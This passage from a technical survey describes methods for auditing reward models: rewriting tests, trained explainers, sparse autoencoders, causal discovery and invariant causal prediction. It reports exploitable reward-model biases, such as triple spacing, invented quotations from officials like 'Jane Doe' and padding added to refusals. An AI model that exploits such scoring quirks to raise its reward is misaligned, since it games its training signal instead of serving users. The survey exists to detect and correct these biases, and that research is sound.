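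The search found the preference for triple spaces on questions about political events and figures. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the score, and so did doubled words, the next variation. Extra spaces raised it, and a further variation specified three spaces. In the final test, triple spacing added 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the spaced version only 2% of the time.

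Wang and colleagues measured the effect of triple spacing on all 20 topics. It ranged from +2.4 points for conspiracy theories to −3.7 for workplace emails, and was clearly positive for eleven topics and clearly negative for seven. The average was only about 0.07 points, so a search that pooled the topics would probably have missed a large effect. The same model rewards lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, which is another reason to search one topic at a time.

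When users asked about plausible events that had never happened, the reward model was also biased towards answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or organisation. In one example, the original answer said that information about a newspaper's corrections could not be provided. The rewritten answer added a denial from an invented editor, "Jane Doe". Such quotations raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but the judge preferred them in only 8% to 18% of comparisons, depending on the rewriter.

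The largest of the ten effects, an increase of 2.5 to 3.2 points, came from suggesting that a user who wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. The judge usually rated the suggestion as undesirable, but some readers might find it considerate. Whether it is a fault depends on the standard of quality, which here came largely from one language model. Wang and colleagues also removed candidates they did not think people would find undesirable.

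### Training a model to explain scores

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to propose the features. Given a prompt and two scored responses, this explainer lists features that may account for the difference in scores. It first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 examples, then proposes features for 4,000 pairs. A feature passes if adding it to the lower-scoring response raises the score and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers it. Further training makes the explainer more likely to propose features like those that passed. It can then explain new pairs without testing every proposal.

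The researchers compared the explainer with GPT-4o and with contrastive explanations, a method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. That method rewrites responses along a fixed list of 15 broad attributes, such as clarity and informativeness, and records whether the reward model's preference changes. Each method supplied three features for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the percentage of features that passed in both directions. The explainer in this comparison was built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

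| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation only | Explainer after rewriting feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Imitation alone did no better than GPT-4o, so the gain came from the rewriting feedback. More than half of the trained explainer's proposals still failed, though they did much better on a correlational measure. For FsfairX, a judge given only the proposed feature picked the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time. A feature can therefore predict which response scores higher without affecting the scores.

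The success rates count any change in the expected direction, however small. The comparison also disadvantages contrastive explanations, because the instructions for adding a feature forbid the rewriter to correct mistakes or add facts, which makes an attribute such as informativeness difficult to increase. The feedback may have taught the explainer to propose features that are easy to edit, as well as features that the reward model uses.

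Starting from the higher- and lower-scoring responses creates a further problem. A response that already scores well has more ways to get worse than to get better, and the reverse is true of one that scores badly, so some edits will pass the test regardless of which feature they were meant to change. Control edits to the same responses would show how often this happens.

To find possible biases, the researchers kept features that passed in both directions on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then combined and filtered these features. This left six possible biases for RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, repeating the user's context and adding a precise statement of confidence.

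### Candidates from sparse autoencoders

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each list from a few active features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, so they can include candidates that neither an auditor nor a language model would have proposed.

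Researchers have applied the technique to reward models since 2024. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o describe the texts that activate each feature, then classifies the feature as positive or negative according to whether its activity correlates with human preferences. One positive feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. This correlation does not show how much a feature changes the score.

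An auditor can also switch off a feature inside the reward model and score the same text again, which shows whether the score depends on that feature. The description of the feature may still be wrong, so the auditor should also edit responses to match it and see whether the score changes as expected. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features with sparse autoencoders before settling on their own search. They had less success with the autoencoders but still consider the approach worth pursuing.

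In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues look for features in preference data instead of in a reward model. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. The autoencoder learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. The researchers keep the description only if it predicts the feature's activity in other pairs.

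They then estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice with length held fixed. Together, the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, averaged across datasets. In one dataset, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

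Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations, because the equation adjusts only for length. In one dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Political dislike of the topic is a less likely explanation, since most of the annotators were centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic, even in answers where it is relevant. The feature is therefore a good candidate for a rewriting test, which is needed to find its effect on a reward model's score.

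One of their experiments intervened on the training data. In votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request was associated with a 31-point lower win rate, and many of the winning answers were unsafe. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The labels on those pairs therefore affected what the model learned, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of refusal, because the responses also differed in other ways.

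### False discoveries

A search that tests hundreds of features will find some by chance. If none of 320 candidates had any effect, about 16 would still pass a 5% significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so a candidate among 320 needs an original p-value below about 0.00016. This limits the chance of even one false discovery, but it can reject real effects.

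Ravuru and Srivastava use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It then accepts the first $k$ features. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.20 and $\alpha = 0.05$, it accepts four features, while Bonferroni accepts one. Ravuru and Srivastava also require each pattern to pass again on held-out data.

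A search favours candidates whose effects happened to look large, so Wang and colleagues tested the survivors on new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction, and the 17 final candidates on another unseen set. For the final test, they required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. They took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it, corrected it for the number of candidates, and required the result to be below 0.01.

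The rewriter can also bias the selection. To save money, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini during the search. In the final results, GPT-5 mini gave the largest effect of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 candidates, when about six would be expected if the rewriters were interchangeable. Long bullet points in answers about TikTok added 6.4 points when GPT-5 mini wrote them, but only 0.3 and 1.0 with the other two. The search may have picked features that suited GPT-5 mini's way of writing, or GPT-5 mini may make stronger edits. In either case, an auditor should estimate effect sizes with rewriters not used in the search.

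The two-out-of-three rule can also pass a feature that the third rewriter's results contradict. One of the ten confirmed biases, encouraging believers in a conspiracy theory to document their observations, added 1.7 and 2.1 points with two rewriters, but the change with the third was −0.2, with a margin of error of 0.3.

### Descriptions that miss the real cue

A feature can pass every statistical test and still have a misleading name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the unsourced quotations were a special case of a broader feature, so before seeing the final results they wrote a description that covered any specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points, about twice the effect of adding a quotation. A developer who trained the model to ignore fake quotations might leave the broader preference in place.

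Some of the other biases may also share a cause. Wang and colleagues published three random examples each of the quotations, the mental health suggestion and descriptions of mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. In eight of these nine examples, the original response was a refusal of one or two sentences, and the rewriter usually just added a sentence. The reward model may favour almost any relevant addition to a bare refusal. An auditor could test this by adding a harmless sentence on the same subject to each refusal and comparing the scores.

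*RewardExplainer* gives a similar example with the question "Why can cattle fly?" The proposed feature was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled about whether cattle have wings. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which raised the score by 2.7 points but also made the answer clearer and more accurate. In the higher-scoring response, the rewriter moved a correct answer from the beginning to after the explanation, and the score fell by 1.3 points. The second edit is a better test of the feature because the response is correct both before and after the change.

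Broad summaries can also omit when a preference holds. The 15 general preferences that *RewardExplainer* reports for RM-Mistral-7B include one for plain answers with little digression and another for answers that expand beyond the question. Both may be right for different prompts, but neither description specifies which prompts it applies to. An auditor should test narrower and broader versions of a feature on several kinds of prompt before naming it.

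### Features absent from the samples

Comparing responses cannot reveal a feature that none of them has. A random sample of 100 responses has a 63% chance of including a feature that occurs in 1% of responses, but less than a 10% chance of including one that occurs in 0.1%. A feature that every response shares is just as hard to find, because it cannot explain any difference in score. Movva and colleagues make the same point about preference data, which can measure a preference only if the two responses in a pair differ in that respect.

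Wang and colleagues tested recall, the share of real biases that a search finds, by planting biases in a reward model's scores. They altered the scores to favour section headers, lists or an opening such as "Sure", and added random noise. The language model proposed the right feature most often when a good share of the responses had it and a good share lacked it. Each success rate came from only ten trials, so the figures are rough.

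The language model still proposed relevant features when noise almost hid the planted preference. Wang and colleagues infer that the model does not rely strictly on differences between high and low scores. It may partly be guessing, and openings, headers and lists are easy to guess because they are conspicuous and well known. Recall could be much worse for an unfamiliar feature. The test also covered only the first step of the search, so it does not measure how many biases survive the later steps.

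Variation can lead the search to features that don't appear in the sampled responses. When Wang and colleagues checked the original responses, 5 of the 17 final candidates, including the triple spaces, had a measured frequency of 0.0%. But the search reached the triple spaces only because one response contained a typo, and 13 of the 20 topics produced no candidates. An auditor can improve the chance of finding features by sampling from more varied language models, asking them for unusual styles, and repeating the search on responses from a policy partway through training. By then the policy may have started to produce rewarded features that were too rare to appear in the first sample.

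## Causal discovery from preference data already collected

Developers already have large amounts of data from scored responses and human votes. Causal discovery uses patterns of dependence and independence in such data to infer which variables cause which. At best, it gives an auditor a short list of features that may directly affect the outcome and grounds for dropping the rest. The list depends on assumptions that the auditor can't fully check with the same data, so the auditor should still confirm each feature with the rewriting test that Reber and colleagues developed.

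### From a table to a graph

The input is a table with one row per response, one column per measured feature and one column for the outcome, such as a reward model's score. Constraint-based methods check whether each pair of columns is still related when other columns are held fixed. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among rows with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, review these tests and the algorithms that use them. The best-known algorithm is PC, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991:

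1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the edge between two variables if they are independent, either outright or with some of their neighbours held fixed. Try small sets of neighbours before larger ones, and record the set that separated the pair.
3. Find each chain X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no edge. If Z was not in the set that separated X from Y, point both edges into Z.
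4. Orient any other edge for which one direction would create a cycle or a new pair of arrows meeting at a variable.

Suppose an auditor records the accuracy, politeness and length of several thousand responses, together with their scores, and the tests give these results:

| Pair | Result of the tests | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and politeness | Independent | Removed |
| Length and politeness | Independent | Removed |
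| Length and score | Independent once accuracy is fixed | Removed |
| Length and accuracy | Always related | Kept |
| Accuracy and score | Always related | Kept |
| Politeness and score | Always related | Kept |

PC found accuracy and politeness independent without holding the score fixed, so it puts no edge between them and points both of their edges into the score. It does this because two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is fixed. Among responses with the same score, the rude ones tend to be more accurate, because a rude response needs more accuracy to reach that score.

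The edge between length and accuracy has no direction. Averin and colleagues explain that a chain of causes and a fork, in which one variable causes two others, produce the same independences. The data therefore fit a graph in which accuracy leads to length just as well as one in which length leads to accuracy.

### The direct causes of a model's score

An auditor may need to find only the score's Markov blanket, not the whole graph. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest useless for predicting it. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the example, the score's blanket consists of accuracy and politeness.

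The Grow-Shrink algorithm searches directly for the score's Markov blanket. It starts with an empty set and adds any feature that is related to the score when the features already in the set are held fixed. When it can add no more, it removes each feature that the others make redundant.

Reward models make causal discovery easier in one respect, because the text determines the score and the score can't alter the text. The score's Markov blanket among the features therefore contains only its direct causes. The auditor can have the software forbid arrows leading out of the score, and should leave out any column computed from the score, such as a response's rank. Datasets that retain only high-scoring responses cause a similar problem. A rude response probably got into such a dataset by being accurate, so accuracy and politeness will look negatively related even if neither affects the other.

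Causal discovery is difficult here because the score can depend on anything in the prompt and response, but the table of features contains only a few coarse summaries of them, often with errors. A feature may look like a direct cause of the score only because the table lacks a better description of what the model responds to.

### The causal Markov condition

Removing edges makes sense only if independence reflects the causal graph. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are fixed. An imperfect record of a variable may violate this condition even if the variable itself satisfies it.

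Return to the reward model that pays 2 points for correctness and nothing for length, where 80 of 100 long responses and 40 of 100 short ones were correct. Now suppose that whoever recorded correctness made a mistake on 20% of the responses in every group. The average scores become:

| | Long responses | Short responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as correct | 1.88 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
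| Recorded as incorrect | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Length made no difference to the score when true correctness was held fixed, but it seems to add about half a point when recorded correctness is held fixed instead, because a long response marked incorrect is more likely to be correct than a short one marked incorrect. The PC algorithm would keep a false edge between length and the score, and a larger sample would only make that edge look more certain. An auditor who uses a language model to fill in the columns should therefore estimate the model's error rate on a sample that people have checked.

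### Hidden common causes

PC also assumes that the table includes every common cause of the variables in it. In the example, careful writers might produce responses that are both longer and more accurate. If the table doesn't record how careful the writer was, PC will treat the edge between length and accuracy as an effect of one on the other.

FCI (Fast Causal Inference), which Spirtes and colleagues published in 1995, drops this assumption. It starts much as PC does, runs further tests to allow for unmeasured variables, and marks any end of an edge that the tests leave undetermined. Averin and colleagues note that it can require far more tests than PC. Its conclusions are also weaker. On the example data, FCI would rule out the score as a cause of accuracy or politeness, which the auditor already knew. It would not determine whether accuracy raises the score or whether the two share a hidden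 cause. For instance, careful writers may be more accurate and also give more detail, and the reward model may be scoring the detail.

An extra column in the data can sometimes show whether a feature affects the score or only shares a hidden cause with it. Suppose some responses came from a language model with a search tool, which improved their accuracy. If access to the tool is unrelated to the score among equally accurate responses, and the auditor specifies that accuracy did not affect access, FCI can conclude that accuracy affects the score. A hidden cause of both accuracy and the score would have made access and the score related among equally accurate responses.

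A hidden cause can affect a reward model's score only through some property of the text, which an auditor could in principle measure or edit. Human ratings also depend on the reader's knowledge, mood and purpose, which may not appear in the text.

### Faithfulness

The causal Markov condition says that certain features of the graph imply independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from coincidence. Both PC and FCI need faithfulness.

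It fails when two effects cancel. Suppose that each extra unit of length adds 1 point to the score directly but also lowers clarity by 1 unit, and that each unit of clarity is worth 1 point. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ standing for unrelated variation,

$$\text{clarity} = -\text{length} + e_1$$

$$\text{score} = \text{length} + \text{clarity} + e_2 = e_1 + e_2$$

Length cancels out, so length and score are independent even though the model rewards length. PC first tests pairs with nothing held fixed, so it deletes the edge between length and score and never tests it again. Length and clarity are still related, as are clarity and score, and PC separated length from score without holding clarity fixed. By its rules, both remaining edges must point into clarity, so it draws an arrow from score to clarity. An auditor who knows that a score can't change a text would recognise this arrow as a warning.

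Grow-Shrink does better here. It leaves length out at first and adds clarity, then tests length again with clarity held fixed, finds a strong relation and adds length too. If the table had no column for clarity, no test on these data would reveal the effect of length. A rewriting test would reveal it if the rewriter were told to keep the text equally clear.

A developer could produce an exact cancellation on purpose by adjusting a length penalty until length and score are uncorrelated. This balances one effect against another, so the reward model may still rely on length when the other features stay fixed.

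Near-duplicate columns cause a related failure. Word count and character count each add almost no information about the score once the other is fixed. PC may then remove both edges to the score, making it look as if length doesn't matter. The auditor should merge such columns before running PC.

Some features matter only in combination. A reward model might give a point when the tone of the response matches the tone of the prompt, formal with formal or casual with casual. If formal and casual are equally common in prompts and in responses, and the two tones are unrelated, neither the prompt's tone nor the response's tone predicts the score alone. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) studies such relations and proposes a version of Grow-Shrink that tests variables in groups. It also shows that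 effects that are easy to find in large samples can be missed in small ones. In one simulation, the outcome was usually 1 when exactly one of three inputs was 1, and usually 0 otherwise. Ordinary Grow-Shrink found 28% of the Markov blanket with 100 samples and all of it with 1,000. The new method found all of it with 100 samples when it considered enough variables together.

### Errors in the tests

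Every edge depends on a statistical test, and early mistakes affect later steps. Averin and colleagues consider correct test results probably the most fragile of the assumptions in practice, though also the one that analysts can do most about. The usual test for continuous variables is Fisher's Z. It takes the partial correlation $r$ between two variables, which is their correlation after a linear adjustment for $k$ others, and computes from $n$ responses

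$$\sqrt{n-k-3}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

A test statistic beyond ±1.96 counts as evidence of dependence at the 5% level. With 100 responses and no other variables held fixed, the test treats any correlation weaker than about 0.20 as independence. With 10,000 responses, the threshold falls to about 0.02. With more data, PC is less likely to miss a real cause but more likely to report a false one because of a small recording error. The formula assumes roughly linear relations and normally distributed variables, which is doubtful for features such as the presence of a list.

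Tests for categories avoid that assumption but need much more data. Holding ten yes-or-no features fixed divides the responses into 1,024 groups, so 5,000 responses give fewer than five per group on average. Many groups will have no variation left to compare, which is the same overlap problem as before.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, offer a test that could show whether a list of features is incomplete. Their method, CLEAR, predicts the rating of each response from the listed features alone and records the error $r_i$. It then links responses whose texts have similar embeddings and computes, over all linked pairs,

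$$T = -\frac{\sum r_i r_j}{\sqrt{\sum r_i^2 r_j^2}}$$

If the list captures everything in the text that affects the average rating, the errors of similar texts are unrelated and $T$ follows a standard normal distribution. If similar texts tend to have errors in the same direction, something else in the text predicts the rating.

They applied the test to 3,400 replies from OpenAssistant, a collection of assistant dialogues that volunteers wrote and rated. The listed features were the lengths of the prompt and reply and the number of ratings. The content of the replies predicted quality ratings beyond these features, with a p-value of 0.002. An older method gave 0.077 on the same data. They also found that content predicted a language-model judge's preferences after they adjusted for length and other recorded characteristics. Neither result is surprising, since nobody expects length to account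 for all of quality. The test also doesn't identify the missing feature. It would be more informative if an auditor had first assembled a long list of features and believed it was complete.

The choice of test can greatly affect the rate of false alarms. In a simulation where the null hypothesis was true, a competing method that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so in 95.6% of runs with 500 samples, compared with 5.4% for CLEAR.

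### Published uses

Nobody appears to have published a study that runs PC or FCI on the scores of a reward model or a language-model judge. The case for doing so therefore rests on theory and related applications.

*Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the closest method to causal discovery from existing preference data. In this method, COAT, a language model reads texts, proposes factors that may explain their ratings, and records the value of each factor in every text. COAT then runs FCI, a causal discovery algorithm, on the resulting table. The language model proposes further factors using the texts whose ratings the current factors explain badly.

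The test of COAT used 200 artificial reviews of apples, which GPT-4 wrote from known values of factors such as size, aroma and taste. Juiciness was related to the rating but lay outside its Markov blanket, so a good method had to reject it. With GPT-4o, an average of 79% of the causal links COAT reported were correct, compared with 45% when GPT-4o judged the direction of each pair of factors by itself. Both approaches found all the true links. The gain was less clear with LLaMA3-70b, where COAT raised the share of reported links that were correct from 51% to 70% but lowered the share of true links found from 92% to 75%.

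This is a favourable test, because each review was written to express a few factors that a reader could name, whereas a reward model may respond to triple spaces or to something that has no name. Recording the factors also needs care. GPT-4's mistakes seemed unrelated to the factors themselves, but the same check on GPT-3.5 gave a p-value of 0.03, which suggests that its mistakes were not purely random.

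*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) comes closer to the right kind of score but uses only one step of the method. In the study, the language model Qwen-Plus graded machine-written test items on two qualities. Both grades were correlated with the item's difficulty, its length, and the length of the judge's written rationale. With rationale length held fixed, the partial correlations for difficulty and item length were no longer significant. The paper concludes that the biases all operate through rationale length.

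That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A non-significant correlation does not rule out a small effect. And if longer items lead to longer rationales, which then change the grade, item length does affect the grade. Holding the rationale fixed hides that effect, so an auditor who wants to know whether longer items receive different grades should not adjust for the rationale.

Causal work on reward models more often assumes a causal graph than discovers one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides response attributes into causal and spurious ones, and its theoretical analysis assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones. Length can easily break this assumption, because making an answer more complete often makes it longer.

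An auditor would have to read a discovered graph with similar caution. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) applies causal discovery to answers from a personality questionnaire and recommends treating the resulting graph as dependent on the assumptions used to produce it. With a reward model, the auditor can then test each arrow by editing responses, whereas researchers can rarely run such tests on personality traits.

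### What human choices can show

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes preference data in medical-study terms. The pair of responses is the treatment, the annotator's choice is the outcome, and the prompt is a possible confounder because it affects both. Adjusting for the prompt is therefore a sensible start. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) adjusts for the prompt, the model that wrote each response, and the position in which the response appeared. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. The length figure was higher in conversations about controversial topics. Adjusting for the prompt makes these associations better evidence than raw averages, but they don't show that readers value length itself, because longer answers to the same prompt may also be more thorough.

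*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) does not interpret its correlations between citations and preferences as causal, but notes that a language-model judge can learn to rely on such features whether or not they cause human preferences. Causal discovery may therefore give different graphs for human votes and a model's scores, with both graphs correct.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the potential outcomes framework from causal inference to set out the conditions under which existing votes could be used to learn how preferences respond to a change in the text. Let $L(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the choice a person would make if shown prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$.

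- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make for that prompt and pair. It fails if, for example, the website cut off part of a response but the dataset contains all of it.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the texts a person sees are unrelated to the choices they would make, so $L(x,y_1,y_2)$ is independent of which $X$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ they received. A weaker version requires this only among people with the same recorded characteristics.
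- **Overlap:** every prompt and pair of responses under study has some chance of appearing.

Overlap cannot hold in practice for whole texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, and no dataset could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that preferences depend on a text only through a smaller number of underlying factors, such as truthfulness and tone. Latent overlap requires every relevant combination of those factors to occur, which is a much weaker condition. Latent overlap helps only if the model learns the right factors from the text.

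In their experiment on UltraFeedback, some combinations of features were rare because truthfulness and instruction following had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data. The reward model was right on 67.8% of new pairs with the same correlation and on 59.7% when the correlation was reversed. Only pairs in which the two features favour different responses show directly how people trade one against the other. If the features were normally distributed, these would make up half of all pairs at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Overlap still holds at 0.9 in the strict sense, but the model has few of these pairs to learn from.

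### User objectives as confounders

Unconfoundedness is doubtful when people write their own prompts, because what they want affects both what they ask and which response they choose. Suppose that 90% of the people who send a chatbot risky requests are checking that it is harmless and always prefer a refusal, while the other 10% want help and never prefer a refusal. Refusals then win 90% of the votes on risky requests. If the same requests came equally from both groups, refusals would win 50%. Adding variables that describe the text would not correct the figure, because the missing variable is the user's objective.

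Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem with HH-RLHF, which contains separate sets of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They made the user's objective influence both the type of prompt and the preferred response, and varied how closely the objective and the prompt type were linked. They compared three architectures:

- a standard reward network without separate outputs for the two objectives;
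- a multihead network, with shared early layers and a separate output for each objective;
- an adversarial multihead network, which also trains a second component to guess the objective from the shared layers, and trains those layers to prevent it from succeeding.

The adversarial network performed best on combinations of objective and prompt that were rare in training. This is plausibly because the harmlessness output in an ordinary multihead network learns almost entirely from risky prompts, so it has little relevant training when a user with that objective asks about cooking. Making the shared layers' representations similar for both groups of users makes each output more likely to generalize to the other group's prompts.

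This repair has drawbacks. The type of prompt may legitimately matter to a user's choice, and training the network to remove information about the objective could also remove some information about the prompt type. The method also needs a record of each user's objective, which most preference datasets lack. And if no user with a given objective sends a certain kind of prompt, any prediction for that combination is an extrapolation, whatever the architecture.

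Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore argue for targeted interventions when collecting data. A platform could ask users what they want from a conversation, then have some of them vote on randomly chosen prompts and responses. Even a modest number of these votes would cover combinations of goals, prompts and responses that ordinary use rarely produces. If nobody can run such an experiment, an auditor can still compare existing groups of users or sources of data to see which links between features and preferences hold in all of them.

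## Selecting features whose link to preference holds across environments

Preference data usually come from several environments, such as different websites, years, countries or groups of annotators. A feature that accompanies quality in one environment may not accompany it in another. If readers choose responses for their accuracy, accuracy will predict their choices in the same way everywhere, but the link between length and their choices will vary with how often the longer response is also the more accurate one. An auditor can therefore look for the causes of preference in existing votes, without editing any text, by checking which links stay the same across environments.

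Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that the outcome $Y$ in environment $e$ follows

$$Y^e = g\left(X^e_{S^*},\ \varepsilon^e\right)$$

where $X^e_{S^*}$ stands for the direct causes and $\varepsilon^e$ for random variation unrelated to them. The features may have any distribution in each environment, but the function $g$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon^e$ must be the same in all of them. Indirect causes need not have a stable link. If research makes answers more accurate and accuracy wins votes, the link between research and votes depends on how often the research succeeds. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, later used the same principle in reinforcement learning to find which parts of an agent's observations matter for its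 reward.

### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests sets of features instead of single ones:

1. Record the same features and the outcome in every environment.
2. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, test whether the outcome depends on that set in the same way in all environments.
3. Discard the sets that fail.
4. Return the features that belong to every remaining set.

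Suppose readers compare each response with a fixed reference answer and prefer the response 80% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad, whatever its length. In environment A, half of the responses are good. 90% of the good responses are long, compared with 10% of the bad ones. In environment B, 80% of the responses are good, and length is random. The table shows how often readers prefer a response to the reference.

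| Set of features | Environment A | Environment B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 68% | Fails |
| Length | Long 74%, short 26% | Long 68%, short 68% | Fails |
| Quality | Good 80%, bad 20% | Good 80%, bad 20% | Passes |
| Quality and length | Good 80%, bad 20%, at either length | Good 80%, bad 20%, at either length | Passes |

In A, nine out of ten long responses are good, so readers prefer a long response 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. In B, only eight out of ten are good, which gives 68%. Length alone fails because these rates differ. Quality and length together pass, as quality alone does, because length makes no difference once quality is fixed. ICP returns quality because it is the only feature in both sets that pass.

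This result depends on the difference in quality between A and B. If half of the responses were good in both, readers would prefer 50% of responses in each, and the empty set would pass. ICP would then return nothing, because the empty set contains no features. Length alone would still fail, because readers would prefer 74% of long responses in one environment and 50% in the other, but the auditor could learn this only by looking at the individual tests. An empty result means the data could not identify a cause, so the auditor should not read it as evidence that quality has no effect.

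When ICP does return a feature, it offers a guarantee that most searches lack. Let $S^*$ be the true set of direct causes and $\hat S$ the set that ICP returns. If $S^*$ passes its test, every returned feature must belong to it, because ICP returns only features found in all the surviving sets. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects $S^*$ at most 5% of the time, so

$$P\left(\hat S \subseteq S^*\right) \ge 95\%$$

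The number of sets tested doesn't matter, since only one test has to be right. ICP also doesn't require faithfulness, the assumption that effects never cancel out exactly. But the table must include any cause whose omission would make the link between the recorded causes and the outcome differ between environments.

Errors in recording the features can make the method fail. Suppose someone misjudged the quality of 20% of the responses in the example. Readers would then prefer 68% of the responses recorded as good in A and 76% of those in B, because a larger share of those in B really are good. Quality would fail its test, and so would the other three sets. If every set fails, the auditor should suspect a missing or badly recorded cause.

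The choice of test also matters. For binary outcomes such as votes, Peters and colleagues suggest fitting one logistic regression to all the data and comparing its average error across environments. In the version of the example where half of the responses are good in both environments, length would wrongly pass this test. The regression would underestimate A's long responses and overestimate its short ones by the same amount, so the errors would cancel. Comparing the environments separately for long and short responses avoids this.

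### Choosing the environments

Good environments vary the features without changing how readers choose between responses. An auditor can group votes by the language model that wrote the responses, the topic of the prompt or the date. Peters and colleagues show that splitting a single dataset is also valid if the outcome can't affect the variable used for the split. An auditor can therefore split by topic, since the user writes the prompt before anyone votes, but not by how strongly a reader preferred the winner, which is part of the outcome.

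Groups of annotators are riskier to use as environments. If experts like jargon and laypeople don't, jargon affects both groups' choices, but its link to preference differs between them. ICP would then reject the true set of causes and might return no features. Where groups probably want different things, the auditor can run ICP within each group and use topics or language models as the environments.

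The environments also have to differ enough. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that ICP easily collapses to the empty set when they don't. Too few votes have the same effect, because weak tests fail to reject false sets, and each additional set that passes can only shrink the answer. Merging small environments gives each test more data but hides some of the differences that the method needs. If all the environments are merged into one, the empty set always passes. An auditor who tries several groupings has to apply a stricter threshold to each. Mistakenly assigning some of environment A's votes to environment B makes the two more alike, which reduces power but does not raise the rate of false discoveries.

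A developer who is still collecting votes can create differences between environments on purpose. For example, they could use a weaker language model for a random half of the prompts to change the share of good responses, and ask for shorter answers in another random half to change their length.

### The cost of testing every set

Ten features form 1,024 possible sets, and thirty form more than a billion. Gu and colleagues show that a fast alternative to checking every set is unlikely to exist in general. They consider the simplest version of the problem, with two environments, linear relations and exactly known correlations in each environment. Even then, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features predicts the outcome with the same non-zero coefficients in both environments. A fast method for this problem would also solve a large class of other difficult problems, and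 most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem remains NP-hard even when the environments differ enough to determine the right answer.

The proof concerns the worst case, and an auditor with ten candidate features from an earlier search can test all 1,024 sets. For longer lists, Gu and colleagues propose a regression on the combined data that penalises each feature according to how much including it makes predictions vary between environments. The regression gives the best predictor for the combined data when there is no penalty, and the causal predictor when the penalty is large enough, provided that the features satisfy some further conditions. Intermediate settings can be useful because dropping an unstable cue reduces accuracy wherever the cue still works. For example, if long responses are usually better on a particular website, a model that ignores length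 will predict that website's votes less well.

### Invariant risk minimisation

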